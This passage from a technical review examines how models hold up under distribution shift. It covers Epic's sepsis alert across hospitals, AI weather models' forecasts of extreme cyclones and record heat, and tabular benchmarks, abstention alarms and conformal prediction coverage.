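| Sepsis that began in the emergency department | 39 percent | 44 percent | 72 percent | 60 percent |
| AUROC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Score needed for 60 percent sensitivity | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Specificity | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
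| Positive predictive value | 0.13 | 0.26 | 0.25 | 0.20 |

On the same patients, version 1 had AUROCs from 0.65 to 0.84 and positive predictive values from 0.07 to 0.14. Version 2 did better at every site and every threshold. Comparing the versions on the same patients is fairer than comparing version 2's AUROC of 0.82 at Michigan with the 0.63 from 2021. The new study defined sepsis differently and included people who went home from the emergency department, who are easy to rank below patients with sepsis.

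Including emergency visits that end without admission can raise the AUROC. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) tested a locally trained version 2 on 198,494 encounters at Mass General Brigham, a group of hospitals in the northeastern United States. About two thirds were emergency visits that ended without admission. The overall AUROC was 0.89, but it was 0.75 among patients admitted from the emergency department.

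Version 2 also seems to depend less on doctors having acted already. When Wong and colleagues counted only scores from before the first order for antibiotics, lactate or cultures, the AUROCs were still 0.80 to 0.90. Among patients the model correctly flagged, the median warning came 1.4 to 7.1 hours before clinicians acted, depending on the site. The Mass General Brigham results are more mixed. The researchers reported no significant loss of performance before clinicians recognized sepsis, and excluding scores from after an antibiotic or culture order made little difference. But excluding scores from after the first lactate order lowered the AUROC under Sepsis-3 from 0.89 to 0.75.

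A live alarm can inflate its own measured accuracy. Under Sepsis-3, an infection counts as suspected when a doctor orders a culture and gives antibiotics. An alert may prompt a doctor to do both, so a false alarm could become a recorded case of sepsis. Wong and colleagues found no change in the rate of sepsis after the switch, and all four sites had already been using alerts from version 1. The Mass General Brigham test is more reassuring, because clinicians there never saw the scores and the AUROC was still within the range of the four live sites.

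### What remained after tuning

Even at the best site, about three in four alarms were still for patients without sepsis. MetroHealth had the highest AUROC and specificity, but its positive predictive value was lower than Oregon's because sepsis was less than a third as common at MetroHealth. At Mass General Brigham, no threshold gave a positive predictive value above 50 percent, even those so high that few patients reached them.

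Hospitals also could not use each other's thresholds. To catch 60 percent of cases, Emory needed a threshold of 37 and Michigan needed 14, so Emory's threshold would have caught less than 60 percent of cases at Michigan. Adjusting the threshold locally does not make the score a probability. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues point out that a score of 60 does not mean a 60 percent risk, so each hospital has to work out from its own patients what risk a given score implies.

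The model was also of little use for patients who were already very ill on arrival. Epic advises hospitals to disregard scores from the first hour if no blood count is available, because those scores vary too much. At Michigan, 30 percent of patients with sepsis met the criteria in that hour without a blood count, and the study excluded them. Counting them, a threshold that detects sepsis in 60 percent of the remaining patients detects it in about 42 percent of all patients with sepsis. Withholding an unreliable score is sensible, but a hospital that reads only the reported sensitivity will expect more warnings than it gets.

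The differences between hospitals persisted even though every site had trained its model on its own records. Michigan and Oregon, the two systems represented only by large specialist centres, had the lowest AUROCs. Wong and colleagues think that sepsis which begins during a hospital stay is harder to predict than sepsis which patients already have when they arrive. The Mass General Brigham figures support this. The model trained on that system's own patients had an AUROC for sepsis in the next eight hours of 0.90 in the emergency department, 0.82 on the wards and 0.76 in intensive care. Some of the variation between hospitals therefore comes from how hard their patients are to tell apart, rather than from a failure to transfer. Retraining can correct weights that do not suit a hospital, but it cannot supply information that the records lack.

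### Separating the tuning from the new model

All four sites in the study by Wong and colleagues tuned version 2 before using it, so nobody can tell from their results how much of the improvement came from tuning and how much from the new trees, inputs and definition of sepsis. Running version 2 with and without tuning on the same patients would measure the effect of tuning.

The nearest evidence is a test of the untuned version on 31,951 stays at three Boston-area hospitals, again with the scores hidden from clinicians, reported in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (Tuttle, Maas and colleagues, 2026). The AUROC, calculated from each patient's highest score, was 0.86, well within the range of the four tuned sites. At a threshold of 25, the model caught 62 percent of sepsis cases with a positive predictive value of 14.5 percent. This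 suggests that much of the gain over version 1 came from the new model itself. The comparison is loose, though, because the hospitals differed and the study used a simpler score for organ failure.

The untuned model looked much worse when Tuttle and colleagues judged each prediction separately by whether sepsis followed within eight hours. The AUROC was then 0.62, with 24 false alerts for each correct one. The locally trained model at Mass General Brigham scored 0.84 on a similar measure. Tuning may explain some of that gap, but so may the way the AUROC was calculated. The Boston-area team calculated it for each hour after admission and averaged the results, so the model's score could not benefit from risk being highest soon after arrival. In their data, 72 percent of sepsis cases began within the first 12 hours.

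A common remedy for too many alarms is to silence further alerts for a period after the first. Wong and colleagues recommend this, and in their simulation eight hours of silence greatly reduced the total number of alerts. But when Tuttle and colleagues simulated the same interval, the AUROC for individual predictions fell to 0.53, because early false alarms had silenced later alerts for patients who were by then close to developing sepsis.

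Local training also needs a lot of data. Mass General Brigham used about 250,000 past encounters, which would include roughly 7,000 sepsis cases if the rate was the same as in its later test. A small hospital would take many years to collect that many.

### Between American and European intensive care

Research models show more clearly what happens without any local training. In *The Impact of Evaluation Strategy on Sepsis Prediction Model Performance Metrics* (2026), Do, Rockenschaub and colleagues trained a neural network on a large public database of American intensive-care records, then applied it unchanged to 40,132 admissions at eight intensive-care units in Berlin. Every hour, the network estimated the risk of sepsis in the next six hours. Its AUROC was 0.84 on American patients held back from training and 0.67 in Berlin.

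Two features of the study could have widened the gap. The Berlin records contained no laboratory culture results, so the researchers inferred infection from at least three days of antibiotics, and the network may have been tested on a somewhat different outcome from the one it was trained on. Its inputs also included markers for missing measurements. Whether a doctor has ordered a test can be informative, but what it implies depends on local routine. The AUROC in Berlin also depended on the scoring method, and was 0.61 when the network made a single prediction for each patient six hours before onset.

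Some models still perform well in a new place. Valan, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating sepsis watch generalizability through multisite external validation*, took a model developed at Duke Health and tested it in the emergency departments of Summa Health, another American health system. They found AUROCs between 0.906 and 0.960 across 205,005 encounters at four sites. This was an easier test than Berlin, because the model stayed within one country and emergency departments see the mixture of mild and severe illness in which version 2 of Epic's model also did best.

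Developers can also train a model on data from several places, hoping it will rely on patterns common to all of them. This does not guarantee good performance elsewhere. Epic developed both versions of its model on data from three health systems, but version 1 did badly at Michigan, while the untuned version 2 did fairly well around Boston. The choice of inputs and outcome therefore probably mattered more than the number of health systems.

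In *Evaluating the generalisability of LiSep LSTM for early prediction of septic shock*, Tan, Froese and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of a neural network to predict septic shock, the most severe form of sepsis. They trained one on admissions from Boston, one on admissions from Amsterdam and one on 58,150 admissions from both, then tested them on held-back patients from the two cities. This comparison can show whether one model works at both hospitals, but not whether the pooled model would work at a third. A pooled model can do well partly by recognizing which hospital its data came from, as the pneumonia network described earlier did with X-rays.

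When preparing the data, they also made a mild local adjustment by subtracting the hospital's average from each measurement and dividing by the hospital's standard deviation. This needs no outcomes from the new hospital. It removes harmless differences in how hospitals measure the same thing, but it can also remove real differences between their patients. Suppose lactate averages 2 in one hospital and 3 in another because the second treats sicker patients, and the standard deviation is 1 in both. A lactate of 4 would enter the model as 2 in the first hospital and as 1 in the second, although the danger to the patient may be the same.

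### Decline after installation

A model that suits a hospital when it is installed may not suit it a year later. *Validation is not enough* (Kopanitsa, 2026) reports on four clinical systems in one large healthcare organization, followed for 18 to 24 months. Nobody changed the models or their thresholds during that time. One system was a sepsis alert for the emergency department and wards. Its AUROC was 0.80 in validation, 0.79 in the first six months of use and 0.75 afterwards.

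Calibration deteriorated sooner than the AUROC, so a hospital that monitored only the AUROC would have noticed almost nothing in the first six months. Kopanitsa measured calibration by the calibration slope. At a slope of 1, patient groups whose predicted odds of sepsis differ tenfold also differ tenfold in their actual odds. The sepsis alert's slope fell from 0.99 to 0.86 in the first six months and then to 0.69, at which point a tenfold difference in predicted odds corresponded to only about a fivefold difference in actual odds.

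This may be why Dutta, McMurry and colleagues detected no drift at Mass General Brigham. They tracked the AUROC and a related measure of ranking weekly for less than six months. The AUROC of Kopanitsa's sepsis alert had also barely changed over a period of that length.

The sepsis alert's worsening calibration correlated most closely with missing inputs and changes in which inputs were available, and much less with prevalence or demographics, so changes in the patients did not seem to be the main cause of the decline. The missing inputs were mostly recent vital signs, laboratory results still pending when the software calculated the score, and forms that staff had not yet completed. These are correlations from a single organization, and several things can worsen together over two years without one causing another. Still, they suggest an easy way to monitor the alert. A hospital can count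 missing inputs on the day they go missing, whereas Kopanitsa reports that confirmed sepsis diagnoses took 3 to 14 days to arrive. If late laboratory results are the cause, retraining would only fit the model to poorer data, and the hospital would do better to speed up the results.

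## AI weather models and storms stronger than any in their training data

The hospitals that installed Epic's sepsis alarm differed from those in its training data in many ways at once, so nobody could tell how much harm novelty did on its own. Weather researchers can test the effect of novelty more cleanly by removing one kind of storm from the records, retraining a model on the rest and checking its forecasts of the missing kind. The results matter because evacuations depend on forecasts of a cyclone's path and strength several days ahead.

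### Two ways to compute a forecast

A physics-based model divides the atmosphere into grid cells and uses equations for motion, heat and moisture to calculate how the air in each cell will change over a short time. It repeats the calculation until it reaches the forecast date. HRES, a leading example run by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), has cells about 9 kilometres across. The model uses approximate formulas for anything smaller than a cell, such as a single cloud.

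A learned weather model has no such equations. FourCastNet, an early one, takes 20 global atmospheric variables and estimates their values six hours later. It then uses each output as the next input, so 20 steps make a five-day forecast. It was trained on ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that ECMWF makes by correcting a physics model with observations. Once trained, learned models run 10,000 to 100,000 times faster than physics-based ones.

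### Removing the strongest cyclones

In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) retrained FourCastNet to test whether it could forecast "gray swans", events that are physically possible but absent from the training data. They measured a cyclone's strength by the air pressure at its centre, which falls as the storm strengthens. In the ERA5 dataset, a pressure below 988 hectopascals (hPa) roughly marks a storm of Category 3 or above, and one that stays below 970 hPa for at least 12 hours counts as Category 5. Cyclones are weaker in ERA5 than in reality, so these thresholds apply only within that dataset.

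The researchers built five training sets from the years 1979 to 2015 and trained five models on each, with different random starts. They tested all the models on Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023.

| Training set | What the researchers removed | Forecasts of Category 5 storms |
|---|---|---|
| Full | Nothing | Fairly good, though somewhat too weak |
| Random | A random quarter of the data, but no strong cyclones | About the same as with the full set |
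| No strong cyclones | Every moment with a pressure below 988 hPa anywhere in the tropics, also a quarter of the data | Storms stopped strengthening near 980 hPa |
| None in the western Pacific | Moments with such pressures in that basin | All tested storms there strengthened, many to well below 970 hPa |
| None in the North Atlantic | Moments with such pressures in that basin | As for the western Pacific |

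The random set shows that losing a quarter of the data was not the problem. The models trained without strong cyclones followed a growing storm for about a day, until it neared 988 hPa. After that, the predicted storm hardly deepened, and the typical forecast barely got below 980 hPa, about halfway between the training limit and the start of Category 5. When the forecasts started later, with the storm already stronger than any in the training set, the models predicted it would weaken.

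In 2023, Hurricane Lee's winds rose by 85 miles per hour in a day. Nearly all of the 255 forecasts from models with strong cyclones in their training data reached Category 5, about a day late. Every forecast from the models without them had Lee weakening at first and then slowly recovering, with its pressure staying above 980 hPa for all five days. Officials planning an evacuation from the second set of forecasts would have prepared for a moderate Category 3 storm, and nothing in those forecasts would have shown the error.

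Ordinary testing would not have revealed the fault either. The models trained without strong cyclones predicted global weather, weaker cyclones and the paths of the Category 5 storms as well as the others did. Large-scale winds mostly determine a cyclone's path, and those winds are not rare.

### What counts as new

The single-basin results are more encouraging. A model trained without strong storms from the western Pacific could still forecast some there, because it had learned from strong storms elsewhere. It matched the fully trained models on 3 of the 13 storms tested in that basin. It did worse on the other 10, possibly only because excluding the western Pacific storms removed about half of the strong-cyclone data.

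The examples have to be of the right kind, though. The training set without strong tropical cyclones still contained many storms outside the tropics with pressures below 988 hPa, but these did not help. Those storms get their energy from contrasts between warm and cold air, whereas tropical cyclones get theirs from heat released by condensing water. Wind and pressure are also related differently in the two types of storm.

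A storm that breaks every local record may therefore still resemble storms from elsewhere in a model's global training data. The review *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* (2026) gives the example of Dubai in 2024, where rainfall was roughly twice the regional maximum in the training data. Two learned models, GraphCast and AIFS, forecast it up to eight days ahead, apparently because similar weather had occurred in other regions.

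Sun and colleagues also checked whether the forecast storms obeyed a basic law of cyclones. Above the layer of air that drags on the surface, the inward push of pressure roughly balances the outward forces on the circling wind:

*g* × (slope of a pressure surface) = *V*²/*r* + *fV*

Here *g* is gravity, *V* the wind speed, *r* the distance from the centre and *f* a term for the Earth's rotation. The storms in ERA5 satisfied this balance. FourCastNet's did not within about 200 kilometres of the centre, and training on strong cyclones made no clear difference. Since the fully trained models also violated the balance but still forecast Category 5 storms fairly well, the missing examples were probably the main cause of the failure. Forcing a learned model to satisfy the balance might not prevent that failure.

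The experiment covered one model and one kind of weather. The researchers chose FourCastNet partly because it takes little computing power to train. They expected newer models to have the same weakness, because those also learn to predict the atmosphere's next state from its current one, but they did not test any.

### Record heat, cold and wind

*Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes* (Zhang, Fischer and colleagues, 2026) compared HRES with newer learned models that had not been retrained for the study. It defined a record as a value beyond anything in ERA5 from 1979 to 2017 for the same place and calendar month. In 2020, land outside Antarctica had 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records. One heatwave can account for many heat records because each grid cell is counted separately at each time.

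Across all weather in 2020, the learned models GraphCast and Fuxi beat HRES on temperature at most lead times, and those two and a third learned model, Pangu-Weather, beat it on wind. But for record-breaking heat, cold and wind, HRES had smaller errors at almost every lead time, with the widest gap in the first few days. The same pattern appeared in 2018. The learned models also forecast too few records, and their errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the weather broke the old record. Zhang and colleagues described this as an implicit cap near the most extreme value in the training data.

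Six months later, Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, argued that much of this gap came from comparing two different kinds of forecast. The learned models in the earlier study give a single value, chosen to minimize the average squared error. Suppose the evidence points to 40 °C, but such days are rare, and the temperature after similar evidence averages 38 °C. The model will forecast 38 °C, which reduces its error over all days but is too cool for the days that do reach 40 °C. HRES makes no such adjustment. The adjustment is larger for more extreme weather, so it explains errors that grow with the margin by which a record is broken just as well as a cap does.

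Wessel and colleagues therefore compared ensembles, which are sets of forecasts that show a range of possible outcomes, in this case for heat over land in 2022. One came from ECMWF, which runs its physics model 50 times from slightly different starting states. Another was the same ensemble with a standard statistical correction fitted to earlier forecasts. The other two came from the learned models WeatherGen and WeatherNext 2.

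| | Physics ensemble | Physics ensemble, corrected | WeatherGen | WeatherNext 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Records hotter than every forecast in the ensemble | 39–45 percent | 9–16 percent | 11–21 percent | 9–17 percent |
| Improvement in Brier score for records, three days ahead | – | 14 percent | 21 percent | 24 percent |
| Records observed for each one expected | 1.48 | 0.72 | about 0.95 | 0.97 |

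The Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 for a record and 0 otherwise. Both learned ensembles scored better than the physics ensemble, with or without its correction. The corrected physics ensemble missed few records, but only because it predicted too many.

The choice of reference data affects this result. The table uses ECMWF's operational estimate of the weather, which developers had used to fine-tune the two learned models. When judged against ERA5, the physics ensemble was better at forecasting records three days ahead. The learned models again did better against measurements from 5,778 weather stations, by 7 to 19 percent on the Brier score, but half of the heat records at those stations were hotter than every forecast from the learned ensembles.

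This only partly answers the earlier study. Zhang and colleagues also raised and lowered each model's forecasts before counting hits and false alarms, which should offset a tendency to underestimate extremes, and HRES still identified records better than GraphCast. However, Wessel and colleagues cite *Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (2026) among studies which found that single-value learned forecasts carry more information about extremes than physics-based ones, once both have the best possible statistical correction.

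Neither comparison repeats the test in which cyclones were missing from the training data. The heat that broke London's record in July 2022 would be ordinary in many other places in ERA5, so a learned model could draw on data from those places. Wessel and colleagues say their results do not rule out a limit on extrapolation, but the results show that any such limit does not yet make learned forecasts of record heat worse than those of the physics ensemble.

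The latest learned models forecast a cyclone's position better than its strength. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) found that WeatherNext 2, which the paper calls FGN, forecast position better than the physics ensemble for about 90 percent of 41 storms in 2025. However, it underestimated the strongest winds, while the physics ensemble stayed within 10 percent of the reference on average. Strong cyclones were in the training data, so novelty may not explain the bias. ERA5 understates their winds, but fine-tuning on better data did not remove the bias. In an evacuation, such a model could help decide which stretch of coast to clear, but its wind speeds need checking against a physics-based forecast.

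### Joining equations to learned components

If equations help with extremes and learned models are fast and accurate on ordinary days, a hybrid might offer both. The best-known example is NeuralGCM, which Kochkov, Yuval and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Neural General Circulation Models for Weather and Climate*. At each step it calculates

change in the atmosphere = change from the equations of large-scale flow + change estimated by a neural network

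The network supplies the effects of processes too small for the grid, such as clouds, which a physics-based model handles with approximate formulas. Zhang, Rao and colleagues (2025) explain in *Advancing Seasonal Prediction of Tropical Cyclone Activity* that the equations are written so that a computer can trace how each network parameter affects the final forecast. Training can therefore adjust the network to work with the equations. According to *Constructing Extreme Heatwave Storylines with Differentiable Climate Models* (2025), the equations also keep the forecast from becoming too smooth and make the model more stable.

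The 2021 Pacific Northwest heatwave was far beyond local experience. *Testing NeuralGCM's capability to simulate future heatwaves* (2024) used the hybrid model to rerun the event in the climate projected for 2050, about 1.4 °C warmer than around 2000. Chen, Leung and colleagues (2026) say in *Hierarchical Testing of a Hybrid Machine Learning-Physics Global Atmosphere Model* that this much warming may still be within the range the model learned from.

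Wessel and colleagues found no significant difference between NeuralGCM and the physics ensemble on a larger set of heat records for air well above the ground. NeuralGCM did beat the ensemble on most of the less extreme heat. The equations in this hybrid model therefore gave it no clear advantage on records, where one would most expect them to help.

No published test in this group retrains a hybrid model without strong cyclones in its training data. Sun and colleagues warned against assuming that NeuralGCM would pass such a test. The version that Chen and colleagues used has grid cells about 300 kilometres wide at the equator, which is too coarse for its equations to describe the centre of a tropical cyclone, the most important part of the storm.

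### Seas warmer than any in the data

Chen and colleagues tested NeuralGCM further from its training data by raising sea temperatures everywhere by up to 4 °C. Nobody has observed such a world, so they compared the results with those of physics-based climate models, in which the air near the surface warmed by 1.05 °C for each degree of sea warming. In NeuralGCM's 36-year runs, it warmed by 0.97 °C per degree when the seas were 2 °C warmer, but by only 0.75 °C per degree when they were 4 °C warmer. The researchers attribute some of the shortfall to the model's lack of land feedbacks. NeuralGCM's rainfall rose by about 4.1 percent per degree, against 3.4 percent in the physics models.

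The hybrid's error in the stratosphere resembles the chest-drain problem in X-rays. During the training period, the seas warmed while the lower stratosphere cooled, mainly because carbon dioxide was rising and ozone was declining. Neither gas was among the model's inputs. The network appears to have learned that warm seas go with a cold stratosphere, and when the researchers warmed the seas, it produced strong and probably unphysical cooling in the stratosphere. Temperature differences drive the winds, so the equations carried the error into the circulation. The southern jet stream moved towards the equator by 0.64 degrees of latitude per degree of warming, whereas in the physics models it moved 0.38 degrees towards the pole.

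In *AIMIP Phase 1*, Henn, Bretherton and colleagues (2026) ran a similar experiment on several learned and hybrid models. A newer version of NeuralGCM stayed fairly close to a physics-based model, with the land warming more than the sea. In three fully learned models the land cooled, which is implausible. But another fully learned model, DLESyM, did about as well as NeuralGCM, even though it has no equations of motion. This may be partly because its developers fill in "sea" temperatures over land, and the experiment raised those too. Henn and colleagues doubt that such choices explain all the differences between models.

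An explicit model can extrapolate where its equations still hold. The laws of motion apply to wind of any speed, so a physics-based model can produce a storm stronger than any on record. The approximate formulas for clouds, or a network that replaces them, may not hold in such extreme conditions. A model with good equations can also still forecast badly, as the physics ensemble did when it missed the heat records.

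The best way to divide the work between physical equations and learned models may depend on the event. In NeuralGCM, equations handle the large-scale flow and a network handles the small-scale processes. For the floods in North China in July 2023, researchers did the reverse, running a regional physics model that took the surrounding weather from Pangu-Weather instead of a global physics model. According to *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather*, this extended useful forecasts of 400 millimetres of rain from 3 days ahead to 8.5. Pangu-Weather predicted large-scale patterns of a familiar kind, and the regional model calculated the exceptional local rain that resulted.

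In Carbon Brief's *Traditional models still 'outperform AI' for extreme weather forecasts*, Erich Fischer, who worked on the study of records, described the study's results as a "warning shot" against replacing physics models too quickly. He and his colleagues recommend running both kinds. They found that the learned models tended to make errors on the same events, perhaps because they share training data. If three learned models all predict that a cyclone will stay moderate, their agreement is therefore less reassuring than agreement among three independent forecasts, and a forecaster learns more by checking a physics-based forecast.

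## Learned models and abstention methods tested on shifted tabular data

Many decision support systems, including the sepsis alarms, work from tables with a row for each case and a column for each attribute. Anyone who recommends an older or hybrid method because it copes better with shift has to show that it beats ordinary learned models on shifted tables. *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (Gardner, Popović and Schmidt, 2023) measured how well those models do after a shift.

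### The TableShift benchmark

TableShift has 15 yes-or-no prediction tasks built from public records and surveys. For each task, the researchers picked one attribute, such as school or region, and trained models on rows with some of its values. They then tested the models on held-back rows with those same values and on rows with other values. The table shows how much accuracy well-tuned boosted trees lost on rows with unfamiliar values in eight of the tasks.

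| Prediction | What differs in the unfamiliar rows | Accuracy lost (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| A pupil's next answer is correct | School | 34.5 |
| A borrower repays a home equity loan | Outside estimate of the borrower's risk | 22.6 |
| A person on a low income has public health insurance | Disability status | 14.5 |
| A hospital patient develops sepsis within six hours | Length of stay | 6.1 |
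| A diabetic patient returns to hospital within 30 days | Where the patient was admitted from | 5.9 |
| A person has diabetes | Race | 4.5 |
| A person voted for US president | Region | 2.6 |
| A worker earns at least $56,000 | Region | 1.3 |

The researchers kept only tasks where shift significantly changed the accuracy of well-tuned standard models, so these figures do not show how often shift does harm.

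The study compared 19 methods, some of them ordinary boosted trees and neural networks and others designed for robustness. One robust method, for instance, trains a model to reduce its error on the group in the training data where that error is highest, instead of its average error. No method consistently beat boosted trees on the unfamiliar rows. Models that were more accurate on familiar rows also tended to be more accurate on unfamiliar ones, with a correlation of 0.81 across tasks and models.

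The robust methods narrowed the gap in accuracy between familiar and unfamiliar rows, but mainly by doing worse on the familiar ones. For example, a method that scores 80 percent on familiar rows and 76 percent on unfamiliar ones has a smaller gap than one that scores 85 and 78 percent, but the second is more accurate on both. Claims of robustness should therefore rest on accuracy after the shift, not on the size of the drop.

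Accuracy fell most where the share of each outcome changed most. Part of this drop is arithmetic. A model with a sensitivity of 60 percent and a specificity of 90 percent correctly classifies 87 percent of patients when one in ten is ill, but only 75 percent when half are ill. Methods designed to handle changes in outcome shares did not close the gap, and often lowered accuracy on both kinds of rows.

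### Foundation models for tables

TableShift predates most of today's foundation models for tables. Developers train a model such as TabPFN on millions of artificial tables. A user then supplies rows with known outcomes alongside new rows, and the model predicts the outcomes of the new rows without further training.

In *Empirical Evaluation of Out-Of-Distribution Performance of Tabular Foundation Models*, Loza, Chushig-Muzo and colleagues (2026) tested nine tabular foundation models on up to three TableShift tasks. Shift generally lowered AUROC, by between 0.003 and 0.060, and models that did better on familiar rows again tended to do better on unfamiliar ones. One task was the home loan task, on which boosted trees had lost 22.6 points of accuracy. AUROC does not depend on the share of borrowers who repaid, so its much smaller fall suggests that much of the lost accuracy came from a change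 in that share. The comparison is indirect because Loza and colleagues did not test boosted trees.

*Beyond IID* (2026) directly compared foundation models with conventional ones on 142 datasets. Depending on the dataset, the test rows were chosen at random, came from a later period, or came from groups absent from the training data, such as a new hospital or country. Foundation models were clearly better on half of the datasets and matched conventional models on another fifth. Only two properties of a dataset significantly worsened the foundation models' ranking: more than 100,000 training rows, and test rows from new groups. Tuned conventional models, especially neural networks, did better on those datasets. The researchers include developers of both kinds of model.

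Testing on new groups is the nearest equivalent to installing a system in a new hospital, so this weakness matters for decision support, but it has since shrunk. Prior Labs' *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) reports that the company's newer model ranked first overall on this benchmark. Tuned neural networks still led on new groups and later periods, but the new model matched the best of them on datasets with up to 100,000 rows. Part of the improvement on new groups may have come from letting the models use the column that identifies the group. The original benchmark had removed that column from many datasets, and an earlier TabPFN had also done much better with it left in.

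A new method for shifted tables therefore has to compete with tuned boosted trees, tuned neural networks and a recent foundation model.

### Disagreement and distance

These benchmarks require an answer for every row, but a decision support system can also abstain, declining to answer and passing the case to a person. Abstaining can avoid the impossibility results described earlier, which apply to methods that always answer. According to *Learning When to Stop* (2026), any guarantee that holds under arbitrary shift needs either an assumption about the shift or permission to abstain. At the clinic where every patient's marker is 20, a system that declined every value above 10 would make no errors, but only because it would decline every patient.

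To abstain selectively, a system needs some signal that a case is unfamiliar. One common signal is disagreement within an ensemble, a set of models fitted to different samples of the same data or from different random starts. The members tend to agree where the data settle the answer, and they may diverge elsewhere. But members with the same limitation can agree on a wrong answer. *What Random Splits Measure in Polymer Glass-Transition Prediction* tested 300 decision trees that predicted the temperature at which a plastic softens:

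| Test | Average spread of the trees | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar chemical classes | 66.0 degrees | 47.0 degrees |
| Unusually high softening temperatures | 37.5 degrees | 95.7 degrees |

The trees' predictions were closer together where their errors were larger. Each tree predicts an average of training values, so none can predict above the highest value in its training data, and all of them predict too low on the high temperatures. Intervals based on the spread of the trees' predictions should have contained the true temperature 90 percent of the time, but did so 24 percent of the time.

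Another signal is the distance from a new case to its nearest neighbours in the training data. The system raises an alarm if this distance is larger than for, say, 95 percent of familiar cases. But a harmless difference, such as the unusual postcode mentioned earlier, may also make the distance large.

Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust a PFN*, tested 15 alarms on 14 datasets with foundation models. They set each alarm to go off for 5 percent of familiar batches of 128 cases. The shift lowered accuracy by more than 4.8 points on seven of the datasets, and the nearest-neighbour alarm went off for at least 95 percent of the shifted batches on six of these. But it also went off for every batch on five of the other seven datasets, where the shift did little or no harm.

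The researchers proposed an alternative that takes the model into account. They briefly retrain the model's last layers to keep giving the right answers on some familiar cases with known outcomes while contradicting the model's original predictions on the new batch. If the new batch resembles the familiar cases, these aims conflict, and the error on the familiar cases stays high. If the batch is very different, the model can satisfy both aims, so an unusually low error on the familiar cases triggers the alarm.

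With the foundation model TabICL, this method caught at least 99 percent of the shifted batches on six of the seven datasets where the shift was harmful, and 71 percent on the other. It also gave false alarms for every batch on two of the datasets where the shift was harmless. The researchers used known shifted data to choose one setting for each dataset, although a fixed setting did about as well on average. They also proved that no alarm of this type can be perfect, because it responds to any change in the inputs, while the harm depends on whether more inputs now fall where the model is wrong.

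### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction turns a model's probabilities into a set of possible outcomes that has a stated chance of containing the true one. You, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *Missingness-Aware Conformal Prediction Under Cross-Hospital Distribution Shift*, applied it to predictions of death in intensive care. With nine patients and a target of 80 percent, the procedure is:

1. Set aside nine patients with known outcomes who took no part in training. These are the calibration patients.
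2. Give each one a score, equal to 1 minus the probability that the model assigned to what actually happened. If the model put the risk of death at 0.10 and the patient died, the score is 0.90.
3. Sort the scores. Suppose they are 0.03, 0.05, 0.10, 0.12, 0.20, 0.25, 0.35, 0.60 and 0.85.
4. Multiply the number of patients plus one by the target, and round up. Here 10 × 0.8 = 8, so the threshold is the eighth smallest score, 0.60.
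5. For a new patient, calculate the score that each possible outcome would have, and keep the outcomes that score 0.60 or less.

| Predicted risk of death | Score if the patient dies | Score if the patient survives | Prediction set |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.10 | Survival |
| 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.45 | Death or survival |
| 0.70 | 0.30 | 0.70 | Death |

A system can answer when the set contains one outcome and abstain when it contains both. With a threshold below 0.5, the set can also be empty, which is another reason to abstain.

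The guarantee assumes exchangeability, meaning that the nine calibration patients and the new one were equally likely to arrive in any order. The new patient's score is then equally likely to hold any of the ten places in the ranking. The set contains the true outcome whenever that score is among the eight lowest, which happens 8 times in 10, or possibly more often if scores tie. Even a useless model reaches its target, because its sets include both outcomes for many patients.

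The guarantee is an average over all patients, so it can hide serious failures in particular groups. You et al. aimed for 90 percent coverage, meaning that 90 percent of sets should contain the true outcome. One version of their method, built on boosted trees, achieved 89.5 percent in hospitals that had supplied neither training nor calibration data. But among patients who died, only 16.1 percent had a set that included death. Overall coverage could still be close to the target because fewer than 11 percent of patients died. Calibrating by both predicted risk and outcome raised coverage among patients who died to 90.8 percent, but 63.7 percent of all patients then had uninformative sets containing both outcomes.

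### How shift breaks the guarantee

The threshold stays at 0.60 in a new hospital. If the model is wrong more often there, more true outcomes score above 0.60 and coverage drops below 80 percent, though the prediction sets may look as precise as before.

A change in prevalence alone can lower coverage. Suppose the prediction sets contain the true outcome for 98 percent of survivors and 16 percent of those who die, roughly as in the intensive-care test. If mortality rises from 10 to 30 percent, coverage falls from 90 to 73 percent. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) showed this effect with familiar tissue images by changing only how common each class was.

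Larger shifts can push coverage far below the guaranteed level. *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026) tested chronic kidney disease models on a different population. Coverage fell from 0.97 to between 0.22 and 0.25, against a target of 0.90. Logistic regression gave each patient only one possible outcome, and about three quarters of these confident predictions were wrong.

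The damage also varies greatly between tasks exposed to the same event. Lee (2026), in *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift*, trained boosted trees on supply-chain records from before February 2020, calibrated the prediction sets on the first months of the COVID-19 pandemic and tested them on later orders. Across eight tasks, average coverage ranged from 12.4 to 99.9 percent, against a target of 90 percent. On two of the three tasks that failed worst, the models relied mainly on the sales document number, and almost none of those numbers recurred in the later data. Three standard shift detectors flagged all eight tasks, but the strength of their signals was almost unrelated to the loss of coverage. On the tasks that failed, the prediction sets shrank as their reliability fell.

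### Repairs and what they require

The most direct fix is to recalibrate with local patients whose outcomes are known, which restores exchangeability as long as later patients resemble them. A hospital with many such patients could also retrain the model, but fine-tuning, the usual method of continuing to train an existing model on local data, may not be the best way. Tranchellini, Farag and colleagues (2026) compared five strategies on 216,536 intensive-care stays in *Evaluating deep learning sepsis prediction models in ICUs under distribution shift* and found that fine-tuning consistently did worse than the alternatives.

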